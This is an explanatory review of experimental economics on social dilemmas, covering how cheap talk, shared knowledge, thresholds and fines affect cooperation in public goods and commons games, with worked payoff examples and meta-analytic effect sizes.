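# Communication and shared knowledge in social dilemmas: the laboratory evidence

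## The games, and what theory predicts for them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Fishing crews that share a stock of fish face one, and so do countries deciding how much carbon to emit. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have studied such situations by paying people to play small games with the same structure, changing one feature at a time, such as whether the players can talk, what they know about the payoffs, or how often they meet. Much of this work bears on whether people will restrain themselves if they all know of a danger and can talk to each other about it.

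The question is relevant to the companies and states now developing the most capable AI systems. Each may gain by moving faster, but a careless race could end badly for all of them, and they are able to talk to one another. How far the laboratory evidence applies to them depends on which game they are in, so this section describes the games first.

### Two standard dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player social dilemma, in which each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, present it as a choice of effort in a joint enterprise. If Susan and Roberto both work hard, each gets 7. If both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker 8. Susan does better by slacking whether Roberto works (8 against 7) or slacks (6 against 5). Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Roberto's position is the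 same, so both slack and get 6, although both would prefer 7. Mutual slacking is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Players split money between themselves and a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, and that many laboratories have since adopted, four players receive 20 tokens each. A player's income in a round is

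20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four.

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member, including the contributor, receives for every token put into the pot. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. Students who play the classroom version, CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, work through several such cases before they start.

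| Total from the other three | Income from keeping all 20 | Income from contributing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 | 24.8 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, keeping the 20 tokens pays exactly 12 more than contributing them, because a player gives up 1 for each token contributed and gets back only 0.4. Yet each contributed token brings the group 1.6. The game is a dilemma only if the return to the contributor is below 1 and that return multiplied by the number of players is above 1. If the contributor's return were above 1, a selfish player would contribute anyway. If the group as a whole got back less than a token for each token contributed, it would gain nothing from cooperating.

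### How a threshold changes the game

In the basic game, each token contributed does the same amount of good. But some dangers have a tipping point. A fishery, for example, may survive heavy catches up to a certain level and then collapse. Experimenters represent this with a threshold, the total contribution needed to secure a public good or avert a catastrophe.

The game changes if the same four players each lose a further 15 tokens unless all 80 go into the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each still earns 32. A player who keeps 20 tokens while the others contribute now gets 44 minus 15, or 29, so free riding leaves that player worse off than contributing. If nobody contributes, each ends with 5, and a lone contributor would end with minus 7. The game now has two Nash equilibria instead of one, since either everybody contributes everything or nobody contributes anything. This makes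 it an assurance game, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too. Free riding gained a player 12 tokens in the original game, so a loss smaller than 12 would leave the dilemma in place.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, built a bigger game on this principle, with groups of ten. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips to contribute to the group's project: ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1.00 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member. With these payoffs alone, the cheap chips pose an ordinary public goods problem, since a chip costs its buyer 10 cents, returns 5 to the buyer and earns the group 50. But everyone also lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. When all ten players contribute 15 chips, each leaves with €32.50. If one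 of them contributes fewer, the total falls below 150 and that player leaves with at most €22.75. When nobody contributes, each leaves with €16, and no one can improve on that alone, because one person can buy at most 20 chips.

In the closely related collective-risk game, a group must jointly contribute a target sum or risk losing its remaining money. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave six players $40 each and ten rounds to contribute. Groups that fell short of $120 lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Players keep $20 each if they all contribute their fair share of $20, but only $4 each if nobody contributes. Here too, contributing nothing and reaching the target are both equilibria.

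In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett says that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." This is true when avoiding the threshold is worth much more than it costs and the players know where the threshold is. If they are uncertain enough about its location, they can face the dilemma again.

### What talk can do in theory

Players in an assurance game still have to coordinate on the good equilibrium rather than the bad one. In theory, they can do this with the help of cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that do not change the payoffs. In these experiments, cheap talk often takes the form of a pledge, in which a player announces how much they intend to contribute.

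According to Farrell and Rabin, whether a listener should believe such a message depends on two properties. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and do not care much where. If Susan says she is going to a certain restaurant, Roberto should believe her, because her message has both properties. Once he is on his way there, she wants to go there too, and she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

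In the prisoner's dilemma, Susan's promise to work hard is not credible. She wants Roberto to work whatever she plans to do herself, and she still earns more by slacking if he believes her. Believing her would not give Roberto a reason to work either, because slacking is also his best reply to hard work. Similarly, in the public goods game, a player who trusts the other three to contribute the 20 tokens they each pledged earns 44 by contributing nothing, compared with 32 by contributing 20 as well. Standard theory therefore predicts that talk will have no effect where defection is dominant.

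With a threshold, a pledge becomes self-committing, since a player who expects the others to contribute wants to contribute too. But it need not be self-signaling, and theorists disagree about how much that matters. The usual example is the stag hunt, a two-player assurance game. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 9 each, and two who both hunt rabbits get 7 each. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains by talking her partner into the stag hunt, because she then gets 8 instead of 7, so her partner learns nothing from her announcement. The same objection applies to the four-player threshold game above, where someone who plans to keep their tokens ends with 29 if the others contribute and 5 if they do not, and so has an incentive to pledge generously.

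Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal, and the stag-hunt experiments that Agranov reviews in *Communication in Games* support their view. They are more doubtful about talk when players prefer different equilibria. A couple may want to spend the evening together, but if one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight, they may just argue about where to go. A group that has to meet a contribution threshold can likewise argue about how much each member should contribute.

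Agranov also finds a fairly strong consensus that talk raises cooperation in social dilemmas, where theory predicts it should have no effect. The theory could still hold if the money payoffs don't describe what players care about. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player does. Such people are called conditional cooperators. They contribute if others do, and contribute less as others contribute less. Two conditional cooperators who face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are in effect playing an assurance game, in which talk can help them coordinate on cooperation.

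### Games with a known last round

In theory, selfish players contribute nothing when a game is repeated a known number of times, even though others could retaliate against free riders in later rounds. This follows from backward induction. Suppose the four players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, no later rounds remain, so each keeps all 20 tokens. In round nine, players who foresee this realize that nothing they do will affect round ten, so they keep their tokens again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. Fehr and Gächter use this reasoning to predict zero contributions in all ten rounds of their experiment, even when the same four people stay together throughout.

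The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* trace perhaps the earliest example of a social dilemma to David Hume. He imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain from helping each other, but the farmer who harvests first has no reason to return the favor afterwards. His neighbor foresees this, so he never offers to help.

The prediction changes if the game has no known end. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two rival firms that each hold down output until the other cheats, and compete hard after that. This is an equilibrium if both firms care enough about future profits, but so is competing hard from the start. Players in an open-ended dilemma therefore have more than one equilibrium to choose from, much as they do when there is a threshold, and talking may help them choose.

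Backward induction also requires each player to be confident that the others are rational and selfish, that they are confident of the same thing, and so on. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied a game in which one of four players can respond to what the other three contribute. They point out that even a selfish player may benefit from contributing if the one who responds might be a conditional cooperator.

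### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is shared knowledge if everyone knows it, though each may be unsure whether the others know it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates the difference with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. She glares at him, and he says that he is sorry and that it was his fault. Both of them already knew it was his fault, but she could not be sure that he knew until he said so, and now neither can pretend that he didn't know.

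In a one-shot public goods game, the distinction makes no difference to a selfish player, who earns 12 more by keeping the tokens whatever the others know. In the threshold version, it can decide the outcome. Suppose a player expects the other three either all to contribute or all to keep their tokens. Contributing then yields 32 or minus 7, and keeping yields 29 or 5, so contributing has the higher expected payoff only if the player thinks the chance that the others contribute is more than 80 percent. Someone who knows about the 15-token loss but suspects that the others have not noticed it may well put the chance lower. So may someone who is sure that the others have noticed it but suspects that they doubt he has.

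Experimenters usually design the games to remove such doubts. Fehr and Gächter, for instance, publicly announced the number of rounds and made the payoff formula common knowledge.

### How a session runs

A typical session brings a few dozen students to a computer laboratory for an hour or two. Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students in Zurich, from many subjects but not economics, by writing to their private addresses, so that few would know each other. The students earned an average of 41 Swiss francs, about $32 at the time, for roughly two hours. Of that, 15 francs was a fee for showing up, and the rest depended on play. Instructions usually avoid loaded words. For example, Barrett and Dannenberg were interested in climate treaties, but their players read only about poker chips and a joint project.

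Before the game starts, players answer control questions about the payoffs. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked ten and began only after every participant had answered them all correctly. This makes it harder to attribute generous contributions to mistakes in calculating payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg added five practice rounds, reshuffling the groups after each.

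Players decide in private and without knowing who is in their group. Hurlstone and colleagues, for example, put blinds between the terminals, gave each player a pseudonym and paid them in cash in envelopes. Nobody may speak in the standard game, which gives experimenters a baseline for measuring the effect of talk.

The experimenter must also decide whether groups stay together and what players learn between rounds. In fixed groups, which Fehr and Gächter call partners, players can react to what the same people did before. In the strangers version, the computer draws new groups every round, so ten rounds come close to ten separate one-shot games. In the basic version, Fehr and Gächter revealed only the group's total between rounds, so a free rider could not acquire a personal reputation.

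Theory predicts that a group of selfish players will contribute nothing in such a session. In *Public Goods*, Ledyard (1993) attributes to sociologists and psychologists the rival view that altruism, social norms or group feeling will lead people to contribute, perhaps everything they have. He surveyed the early experiments and found both predictions wrong. In a simple one-round game without discussion, contributions usually total 40 to 60 percent of what would be best for the group. He also found that even this simple design involves at least twelve choices, including the number of players, their education, the size of the return and whether they can see each other. For each choice, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions. A difference between two treatments in the same laboratory is therefore much better evidence than a difference between two laboratories.

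## The case that talk sustains cooperation without enforcement

From the 1970s on, several American researchers argued from experiments that people who can discuss a social dilemma will usually agree to cooperate, and that most of them will then do so although nobody forces them to. The best known are the psychologist Robyn Dawes, his frequent collaborator John Orbell, a political scientist, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel Prize in economics. Their view conflicts with Thomas Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," and with standard game theory, which predicts that players will defect when defection is dominant, whatever they have promised.

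Biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on "the tragedy of the commons" persuaded many readers that the users of a shared pasture or fishery cannot save it by themselves. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, described proposed remedies ranging from dictatorship, through "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon," to appeals to conscience. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, objected to the assumption behind much of this advice that resource users are "norm-free maximizers of immediate gains" who cooperate only if outside authorities coerce them. She assumed instead that people make mistakes, reason within limits and follow norms. Field research supported her view. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, for example, crude works of mud, rock and sticks were associated with higher crop yields than modern concrete ones run by national agencies.

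Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, disputed the assumption that people facing strong temptations cannot make credible commitments unless an external agent enforces them. Their argument allowed for groups that police their own agreements, and in some of their experiments players could fine each other. Their results therefore bear on both whether talk alone is enough and what fines add to it.

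### Talk in the commons dilemma

Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, turned Hardin's problem into a game for any number of players. In his example, each of ten players receives $20 for cooperating. A player who defects receives an extra $100, but all ten players then split a $120 penalty equally. The defector's share of that penalty is only $12, so defecting leaves that player $88 better off, whatever the others do. If everyone cooperates, each gets $20, and if everyone defects, each gets nothing. Dawes ended by asking whether a group could ensure cooperation without coercion.

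Four years later he tested one possibility with Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee. They compared groups that could not talk, groups that could discuss the dilemma, and groups that could talk only about something else. They included the last condition to check whether people cooperate simply because they have got to know each other a little. These groups had to estimate what share of a US state's population fell into each income bracket (Hoenow and Pourviseh 2024, *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*). Only the groups that discussed the dilemma cooperated more than the silent ones.

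Some later experiments also found that irrelevant talk had no effect, while others found that it raised cooperation. Hoenow and Pourviseh suspected that the usual design partly explained these mixed results, since players who already know about a dilemma may behave oddly when they are forbidden to mention it. In their experiment with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, some groups discussed an unrelated topic before they had heard of the public goods game. These groups contributed more than silent ones, though less than groups that could discuss the game. Both kinds of talk raised contributions mainly among villagers who were not already close. Dawes and his colleagues were probably wrong that irrelevant talk never helps, but their finding that discussing the dilemma helps more has held up well.

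Mark Isaac and James Walker (1988) studied talk in a repeated public goods game. According to Agranov, face-to-face discussion raised contributions in the next round, and contributions stayed higher in later rounds even though the players no longer talked. This is good evidence that talk sustains cooperation without enforcement, because players who broke their word after the talking stopped did not have to face the others' complaints before the next round.

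Isaac and Walker also found that talk helped groups less when their members had unequal endowments. But they did not tell players what the others had, so the cause may have been missing information rather than inequality. Agranov reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In one set, talk raised contributions when members differed either in their endowments or in how much they gained from the public good, but not when they differed in both. In another, players with large and small endowments shared a resource, and after talking they used it almost optimally in seven of eight sessions.

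### Ostrom's shared-resource experiments

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes how Ostrom and her colleagues studied a common-pool resource, a stock that many people can draw on and that each user depletes for the others. Eight players each received 10 tokens per round in some sessions and 25 in others. They could put tokens into a safe investment with a fixed return or into the shared resource, which paid well at first but less as the group put more in. Each player earned between $15 and $25 for about an hour of play.

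The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the resource altogether. Ostrom measures a group's success by its net yield, meaning what the resource paid beyond the safe return, as a percentage of the most it could have paid. Since the resource's return was a quadratic function of the total investment, a group that put in X tokens had a net yield proportional to

X × (72 − X).

The group's gain is greatest when the players put in 36 tokens in total, which yields 36 × 36 = 1,296. It falls to zero at 72 tokens and is negative beyond that. In the Nash equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets 64 × 8 = 512, a little over 39 percent of the maximum.

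The same formula gives the gain from breaking an agreement. Suppose the group has agreed on 36 tokens, the other seven players have put in 32 between them, and the last player's share is 4. Keeping the agreement earns that player 4 × 36 = 144. A player with 10 tokens who puts in all of them earns 10 × 30 = 300. A player with 25 tokens does best by putting in 20, which earns 20 × 20 = 400. Cheating roughly doubles the player's gain from the resource in the 10-token sessions and nearly triples it in the 25-token sessions. Ostrom compares players in the two kinds of session to farmers who cut trees with handsaws and farmers who have chain saws.

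Groups that could not talk overused the resource, much as theory predicts. They averaged 34 percent of the maximum with 10 tokens and 21 percent with 25. Other groups could meet face to face, either once or before every round, and then made their decisions separately and anonymously. The experimenters did not enforce any agreements. Players typically used the meetings to work out which total would earn the most and how to divide it among themselves. With 10 tokens and a meeting before every round, groups achieved 99 percent of the maximum. With 25 tokens they achieved 73 percent, or 55 percent if they could meet only once. In another variant, players could talk only after enough of them had voluntarily paid towards a fixed fee. They still averaged about 80 percent, compared with 34 percent for groups that could not talk.

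Players in the 25-token sessions broke their agreements 25 percent of the time after a single meeting and 13 percent of the time when they could meet before every round. They could see that the total was too high but not who had defected, so they could only complain to the whole group at the next meeting. Ostrom counts such complaints as a form of sanction, so the single meeting is a cleaner test of whether talk alone is enough. Groups that met only once still lost 45 percent of the possible gain.

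To see what fines would add, the experimenters let some players pay a fee to fine another player after each round. They also showed everyone how many tokens each player had put in, identifying players only by number. The table gives Ostrom's averages for the 25-token game. Its last column subtracts the fees and fines, which reduced the players' earnings.

| Condition | Net yield (% of maximum) | After fees and fines |
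|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21 | 21 |
| Fines only | 37 | 9 |
| One meeting | 55 | 55 |
| A meeting before every round | 73 | 73 |
| One meeting, and fines that the experimenter introduced | 85 | 67 |
| A meeting, and fines that the group voted for | 93 | 90 |

Players who could fine each other but could not talk used the resource a little better but ended up poorer than players who could do neither. They fined too much, and some were apparently retaliating against people they suspected of having fined them. Players who could talk but not fine each other ended up far better off. Groups that met before every round, without fines, kept slightly more than groups that met once and had fines imposed on them.

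The groups that talked and then voted to adopt fines did best, and they broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. Ostrom reads this as evidence that people can govern themselves without an outside authority. It is less clear that the fines caused this result. These groups had chosen to have fines, so they may have contained more cooperative people to begin with. They could also see each player's decisions, which groups with talk alone could not, and that might have led many players to keep their agreements even without fines.

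Other experiments have led to different conclusions about whether fines are worth adding. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also used a game with diminishing returns, and found that fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could talk. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. Communication also did better than penalties in a related experiment published in *Science* in 2010, with Ostrom among the researchers, according to the title of the news release, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). But Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2021), in *Covenants before the swords*, gave players unequal benefits from cooperating, and found that groups with both talk and punishment cooperated and earned significantly more than groups with only one of them, though still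 well below the maximum. Fines may be more useful when group members have reason to disagree about what a fair agreement would be.

### How large the effect is across experiments

Reviewers have pooled these experiments several times. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis covered work from 1958 to 1992, and Agranov lists it among the overviews that support the consensus on talk. Meta-analysts need a common unit to combine experiments that measured cooperation in different ways. They usually use d, the difference between average cooperation with and without talk, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary around the average. Suppose silent players contribute an average of 8 tokens out of 20, with a standard deviation of 6. Players who can talk then contribute an average of 11 tokens if d is 0.5, and 14 if d is 1. If contributions follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means the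 average player who can talk gives more than about 84 percent of silent players do.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found an average d of 1.01, which psychologists consider large. The d was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and only 0.46 for written messages. In the example above, discussion would raise contributions from 8 tokens to about 15, and written messages would raise them to about 11. Balliet found no significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it, although repeated meetings clearly worked better than a single one in Ostrom's 25-token sessions.

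In *Institutions and Cooperation* (2024), Jin, Spadaro and Balliet pooled far more data, 191 comparisons from 76 studies, and obtained a d of 0.46, less than half the earlier figure. One likely reason is that many of the newer experiments run on networked computers and use written messages, for which Balliet had found almost exactly this value. The earlier average may also have been inflated, since small experiments give erratic results and journals may have published mainly those that found a large effect.

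Such a bias usually makes small studies report larger effects than big ones. Jin and colleagues ran two standard tests for this pattern and found no significant sign of it for communication, although the same tests detected it for some other features of the games, such as whether partners stay together. This makes the figure of 0.46 more credible, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 1.01, which rests on less than a quarter as many comparisons. For talk in general, 0.46 is the safer estimate, though the effect is likely larger when people meet in person.

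The same meta-analysis estimates the effect of punishment at 0.60, somewhat above that of talk. The two estimates come from mostly separate sets of experiments, and their margins of error overlap. They also measure cooperation rather than earnings, which makes punishment look better. Ostrom's players who had fines but could not talk would count as a success on cooperation, although they earned less than players who had no fines.

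Jin and colleagues estimate that the true effect of talk in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.69 and 1.62, so in some settings talk may do nothing or even reduce cooperation. This might happen where the temptation to defect is strong. To check, they used an index of how far the players' interests coincide, with lower values meaning sharper conflict. For a prisoner's dilemma, the index is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the best and the worst payoff. In Susan and Roberto's game, it is (7 − 6) ÷ (8 − 5), or one third.

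Jin and colleagues found that talk helped more in games with sharper conflict. It also helped more in ordinary public goods games than in those with a threshold, perhaps because people cooperate more in threshold games anyway and so have less room to improve. The link with conflict lost statistical significance when they looked only at games between real participants, or measured conflict by the marginal per capita return. Still, they found no sign that talk stops working as temptation grows.

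Ostrom's results conflict with this less than they seem to. Her players broke more agreements when they had 25 tokens than when they had 10, but silent groups also did worse with 25. By the averages she gave in 2002, regular meetings added 65 percentage points with 10 tokens and 52 with 25. Her 1998 paper reports different averages for silent groups, 37 percent with 10 tokens and minus 3 percent with 25, which would make the gains 62 and 76 points. So a stronger temptation clearly lowers the cooperation that groups reach by talking, but it may not reduce how much they gain from talking.

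### What kind of talk works

In most of the experiments where communication failed to raise cooperation, players could exchange only restricted messages. Agranov reports that players who may announce only what they intend to do cooperate little or no more than players who cannot communicate. Hoenow and Pourviseh describe a public goods experiment in which players had to signal their intended contributions as numbers on a screen and contributed less than a control group that could not communicate. The format can matter even in threshold games, where pledges should in theory work better. In one such game, where players did not know each other's costs of contributing, open chat raised efficiency, but a choice among set messages about intentions or costs did not.

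One-way messages do poorly as well. In the data that Jin and colleagues analyzed, cooperation was significantly higher with two-way communication than with one-way, and cooperation with one-way communication did not differ significantly from cooperation with none. Agranov describes an experiment in which a leader, either elected by the group or chosen at random, suggested how much everyone should contribute. The others gave more at first, but the improvement soon faded.

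Free written conversation supports cooperation better than any of these, and its effect can last. In one comparison, groups that used email held their contributions steady over many rounds, though at a lower level than groups that met in person. Brosig and colleagues, whose experiment is discussed by Agranov and by Hoenow and Pourviseh, tried to find out what writing lacks. Groups that could hear but not see each other contributed significantly less than groups that met face to face, while groups that met by video conference did just as well as those in the same room. Seeing each other therefore seems to matter, whether or not people are in the same room.

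Balliet found that talk had a stronger effect in larger groups than in smaller ones, even though each promise counts for less in a larger group and a defector is harder to spot. In a later experiment with a shared resource, group size did not change how much face-to-face talk helped. Neither result is much evidence about thousands of people who never meet, because laboratory groups are small enough for everyone to join the conversation. Ostrom drew a similar limit when she likened her silent players to the large, unorganized groups that exploit an international commons. She contrasted them with smaller groups, often within a single country, whose members may be able to talk, coordinate and find ways to enforce their agreements.

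## The case that self-interest returns with experience

When players cannot talk, they start a public goods game fairly generously and then contribute less and less. Ledyard's figure of 40 to 60 percent of the group optimum applies to a single round, and repeated games start in the same range. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 games with 17,940 players. On average, contributions started at 49 percent of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

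Some researchers conclude that most people are selfish and need practice to learn which choice earns them the most. Other researchers think that most people want to cooperate but cut back when fellow players contribute less than they had hoped. The disagreement matters for communication because a promise may reassure a disappointed cooperator, but it gives a selfish player who understands the payoffs no reason to contribute.

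### A typical decline

*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) reports one of the best-known experiments on the decline in contributions, with 70 students from introductory economics courses at the University of Michigan. They played in groups of five, and each received 50 tokens per round. A player earned one cent for each token kept, and every group member, including the contributor, earned half a cent for each token contributed, so the marginal per capita return was 0.5. Everyone knew there would be ten rounds. Thirty students played as partners, in fixed groups, and 40 as strangers, in new groups every round.

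| Round | Partners' average contribution | Strangers' average contribution | Partners giving nothing (%) | Strangers giving nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 26.6 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 22.2 | 23 | 15 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 33 | 15 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 30 | 18 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 40 | 23 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 19.7 | 40 | 25 |
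| 9 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 70 | 43 |

The partners contributed 48 percent of their tokens in the first round and 12 percent in the last, but only two of the six partner groups reached zero in the last round. Nine partners still contributed, at an average of 19.4 tokens each, and five of them had contributed nothing in some earlier round. Those five had evidently noticed that they could free ride, yet they chose to contribute in the last round, when they could no longer lose anything by free riding.

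### Learning, strategy and the restart effect

Andreoni wanted to distinguish between two explanations of the decline. According to the learning hypothesis, players contribute at first because they have not yet worked out that they earn more by keeping their tokens. According to the strategies hypothesis, selfish players understand this from the start but hide it. If they kept everything in round one, the others might learn to do the same, so they can earn more by contributing for a while. As the last round approaches, they have less to lose by being found out, so they stop.

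Strangers have almost nothing to gain from such a strategy, because they play with different people each time. If strategy explained the early contributions, partners should have contributed more than strangers until round ten, when both should have stopped. Instead, partners contributed less in every round, and some people in both conditions kept contributing to the end. The gap varies between laboratories, however, and Fehr and Gächter's partners contributed more than their strangers in the games without punishment. Andreoni's comparison shows that strategy cannot be the whole explanation, but some of his players may still have been strategic.

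The learning hypothesis does not easily explain why strangers contributed twice as much as partners in round ten, when both groups had had equal practice and faced the same incentives. A surprise restart is even harder to reconcile with it. After round ten of his second session, Andreoni unexpectedly announced that the players had finished early and had time for another ten rounds, though he stopped them after three. Players who had learned that contributing loses money should have carried on as before. But the partners' average contribution returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round level, and their next two rounds were similar to rounds two and three. The strangers' average rose only from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens and fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Economists call this jump the restart effect.

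Only 15 partners went through Andreoni's restart, but he cites other experiments with a similar pattern. Mark Isaac and James Walker found conditions in which more than 80 percent of players contributed nothing in the tenth and last round. When they ran the game with people who had already taken part in such an experiment, contributions started high and declined again. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play 25 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each, with a new partner every time, and the restart effect persisted to the end.

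In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), Andreoni returned to the question of mistakes by paying some players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, so that contributing could not make the group richer. Some of them still contributed, presumably because they had misunderstood. He estimated that about half of the cooperative players in the ordinary game were confused, while the other half understood the incentives and contributed out of some form of kindness. He attributed the decline in contributions to "frustrated attempts at kindness, rather than learning the free-riding incentives."

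### Conditional cooperators who give a little less

Fischbacher and Gächter tried to measure this frustration. They asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute if the other three players contributed an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. In each group, the table determined one randomly chosen member's contribution, so careless answers could cost money. The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, each in a new group, and guessed each time how much the others would contribute.

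The tables showed that 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 percent increased their contributions up to a point and then reduced them, and 10 percent fitted no pattern. Most students planned to contribute less than the others. Averaged over everyone, the tables come close to this rule:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others.

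A player who follows this rule contributes 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution, or about 9.5 tokens if the others contribute all 20. Suppose four such players each contribute 8 tokens in round one, the students' actual average, and expect the others to repeat their last contribution each time. Each then contributes 4.4 tokens in round two, 2.8 in round three, 2.1 in round four and 1.9 in round five, and contributions level off just below 1.7. The group contains no free riders, and its members learn nothing new about the payoffs. Contributions fall because everyone gives less than they expect from the others, sees that the others have done the same, and lowers their expectations.

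The students' contributions fell more slowly, by about 0.6 tokens a round. The students adjusted their expectations only partway towards what they had just seen, and they contributed more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. A simplified version shows how partial adjustment prolongs the decline. In it, every player contributes three quarters of what they expect from the others, then moves that expectation 40 percent of the way towards what the others contributed.

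| Round | Expected from others | Contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Contributions now fall by a tenth each round. If the players matched their expectations in full, they would contribute 10 tokens forever.

Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations of this kind with the students' real tables and estimated expectations, and the simulated contributions closely followed the actual decline. When they gave every simulated player the average table, so that no free riders remained, contributions took almost the same path until the last few rounds. They conclude that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway. Their account is also consistent with Andreoni's restart if announcing a new game makes players hopeful again. In the simplified version, group members who again expect 10 tokens go back to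 contributing 7.5.

### The dispute over confusion

The biologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew and several colleagues reject this account. They think that most players are selfish but do not understand the game, and that contributions fall as players learn from their earnings. Their best tool is a game in which all of a player's groupmates are computers. The player cannot help anyone by contributing, so any contribution looks like a mistake. Houser and Kurzban (2002) had used such a design in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, and told each player that the computers' contributions would not depend on what the player did.

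*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found the same types of player among people playing with computers as among those playing with other people. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half the people playing with computers in this study were "conditional cooperators," and they were more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game. They may have thought that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others do, as it does in games with a threshold. If so, the tables that Fischbacher and Gächter collected partly measured how well people understood the instructions.

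Burton-Chellew and West asked how easily players could learn from their own earnings. In the standard game with four players and a return of 0.4, a player's own choice changes their income by at most 12 tokens, and the other three players can change it by up to 24. The player's own choice accounts for a third of the possible range in their income. In a group of 12 it accounts for only 12 percent, and the others' choices can easily hide the cost of contributing. To see how much this matters, the researchers had people put money into a "black box" that returned varying amounts. The participants did not know they were playing a public goods game, or that other players existed.

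With groups of three and a return of 0.4, contributions to the box fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. With groups of 12, or a return of 0.8, they ended at just over 50 percent. Trial and error alone can therefore produce a decline much like the usual one, but only when players can see the effects of their own choices. Across the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster when players had more influence over their own earnings. This is weaker evidence than the black-box results because the published games differed in other ways.

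In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 students in Lausanne play Fischbacher and Gächter's game in fixed groups of four, and varied what the students learned after each of nine rounds.

| What players saw after each round | Result |
|---|---|
| Only their own earnings | Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent |
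| Only the others' contributions | Contributions fell from 47 to 29 percent |
| Both | Contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster than with the others' contributions alone |
| Neither | The decline did not differ significantly from that with the others' contributions alone |

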